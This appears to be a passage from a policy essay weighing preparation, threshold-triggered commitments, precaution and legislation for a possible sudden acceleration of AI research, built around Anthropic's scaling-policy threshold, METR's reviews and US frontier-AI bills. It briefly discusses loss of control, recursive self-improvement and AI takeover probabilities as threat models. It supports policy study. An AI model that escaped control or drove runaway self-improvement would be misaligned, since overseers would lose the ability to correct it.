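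Preparing has the lowest average cost if the probability of a break is between about 6% and 52%. People who put the risk at 10% and at 50% could therefore support the same policy. Someone who puts it at 0.1% would do nothing extra unless the preparations had other benefits, as better cyber defences would by protecting against ordinary criminals.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, make the strongest case for governments to focus on resilience. They argue that resilience doesn't depend on anyone's forecast being right, while drastic controls could concentrate power in a few companies or agencies.

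The main objection to preparation is that it may help least in the worst case. Backups and trained emergency staff help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, but they would do little against AI systems that nobody can shut down. If preparation cut the cost of a break only to 60, the range in which it is the cheapest policy would shrink to between 9% and 34%. So the dispute is partly about how much harm auditors and defences could prevent, which is easier to study than when a break will happen.

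### Commitments triggered by a threshold

A government or company can also decide now what it will do if a measurement crosses a threshold. It then doesn't have to forecast when that will happen or pay for safeguards before they are needed, and it is less likely to talk itself out of acting when the time comes. This works only if it notices the crossing soon enough to act.

The best-documented attempt is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023 and describes as "a voluntary framework". Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what previously took two. Automation must plausibly account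 for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. The policy applies to a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

A doubling in the pace of overall AI progress is a late signal, because researchers' work must speed up by more than that first. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the speedup in researchers' work must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The exact numbers depend on her simple model, but a threshold tied to researchers' speed would be reached sooner than one tied to overall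 progress.

Anthropic has assessed its models against the policy more than once this year. METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out a large acceleration short of full automation.

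In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. An article on Webull adds that Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements.

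| Date (2026) | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Threshold not met |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it; one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a share-offering document | Met, given what it expects from future models |

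As Zinner notes, Anthropic's last two judgements can both be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic and METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so the dispute was only about whether an early warning had been triggered.

Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved lean towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. That is compatible with METR's "plausible". METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, implies slightly more than a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above two. (This is only a rough guide, because that estimate covers a different period and includes causes other than AI.)

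An early warning can be worth acting on even if a crossing is less likely than not. By the cost-loss rule, a one-in-three chance is enough to justify any safeguard that costs less than a third of the loss it would avert. A company that waits until it is more than 50% sure treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed crossing.

Anthropic said that it had met the threshold 118 days after 15 July. At the current rate, the best models' time horizon would have about doubled in that time. The company had warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Judging by expected models instead of observed ones is a sensible remedy, but outsiders can't check the judgement. Forecasts for future models are among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing, and the company has not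 said which models it has in mind or when it expects them.

Meeting the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and by AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to stop would be a stronger safeguard, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on is less likely to make or keep one.

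A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report, and three versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Some revision is useful, since METR objected in the spring that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration short of full automation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned something or because the old one was about to constrain it.

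### Precaution before the evidence is in

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive announced voluntary steps towards a law he would like to see (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lotz reported that they included a delay in training (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh, early training of the company's next model will start at least six weeks late (2026, *AI*). Eadicicco reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

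Another step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait matters. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 75 days after its predecessor. If developers could build each model only with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by 19%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 80% to 120%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the older model while they wait.

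Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down a little. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach the level that worries him. A 14-day wait per generation would add 12 weeks in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which might be long enough for a government to respond.

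The case for precaution is strongest if an event, such as a loss of control over AI, could be irreversible and the evidence would arrive too late to prevent it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Amodei also gives the main arguments against stopping altogether. Authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and delay also harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Häggström's fog metaphor leaves out both points, since a driver who stops loses only time. But it does show a weakness in Amodei's middle course, because nobody can show that a particular speed is safe without knowing where the edge is.

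The cost-loss rule helps state the disagreement more precisely but does not settle it. Under the rule, a slowdown that cost 1% of the loss it averted would be worthwhile for the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group, whose median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, but not for its sceptics, whose median was 0.12%.

### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Its 2026 edition explains that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

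Whether to wait depends on what policymakers would learn in a year and what could go wrong meanwhile. Suppose a safeguard has a one-off cost of $5 billion, and there is a 30% chance that another year of evidence would show it is unnecessary. Waiting then saves $1.5 billion on average. If the safeguard would prevent a $100 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening during the year, waiting costs $1 billion on average, which is less than it saves, so waiting is better. If the chance is 2%, waiting costs $2 billion on average, so acting now is better.

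Evidence sometimes arrives quickly. METR said in its review of the February report that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence. By May it accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a key field had provided the missing evidence. This was possible because Opus 4.6 was on sale and many people could try it. Outsiders learn much less by waiting when a company uses a model only internally, and automated research would begin with such models.

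Testing is also getting harder, as Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update. The saturated tests in Anthropic's August assessment are an example. The case for waiting depends on next year's evidence being better than this year's. A government that chooses to wait should pay for the tests and access that would improve that evidence, or it may face the same choice next year with worse information.

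### How quickly could Congress act?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) that are before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, would have required independent audits and incident reports.
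- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The power to block a model's release suits threats that reach outsiders when the model is released. A sudden acceleration of research would happen inside a company, using unreleased models, so a release licence would come too late to stop it. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act best suits this kind of break, because its evaluators could see the acceleration and the regulator could respond.

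Its weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it this January. At the current rate, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years of full-speed development at 50%, which implies about a 29% chance in the first 18 months if the hazard rate is constant. Regulators need some of that time to hire staff and consult on rules, but a law meant for undated events could start its simplest powers, such as access for evaluators, sooner.

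Congress also has to pass a bill. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The White House can move faster. Its SI Force, a body that deals with advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But a president can usually drop such a requirement as quickly as it was imposed, so it is a weak defence against a break that may be years away.

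The wording of a law can also rule out action on an undated risk. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The Next Web reported that the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That could be impossible until too late for an event that nobody can date, even if its yearly probability was high enough to justify acting. A court could instead ask whether the probability exceeds the cost of blocking the model divided by the harm averted. Anthropic has said that it will revise the draft.
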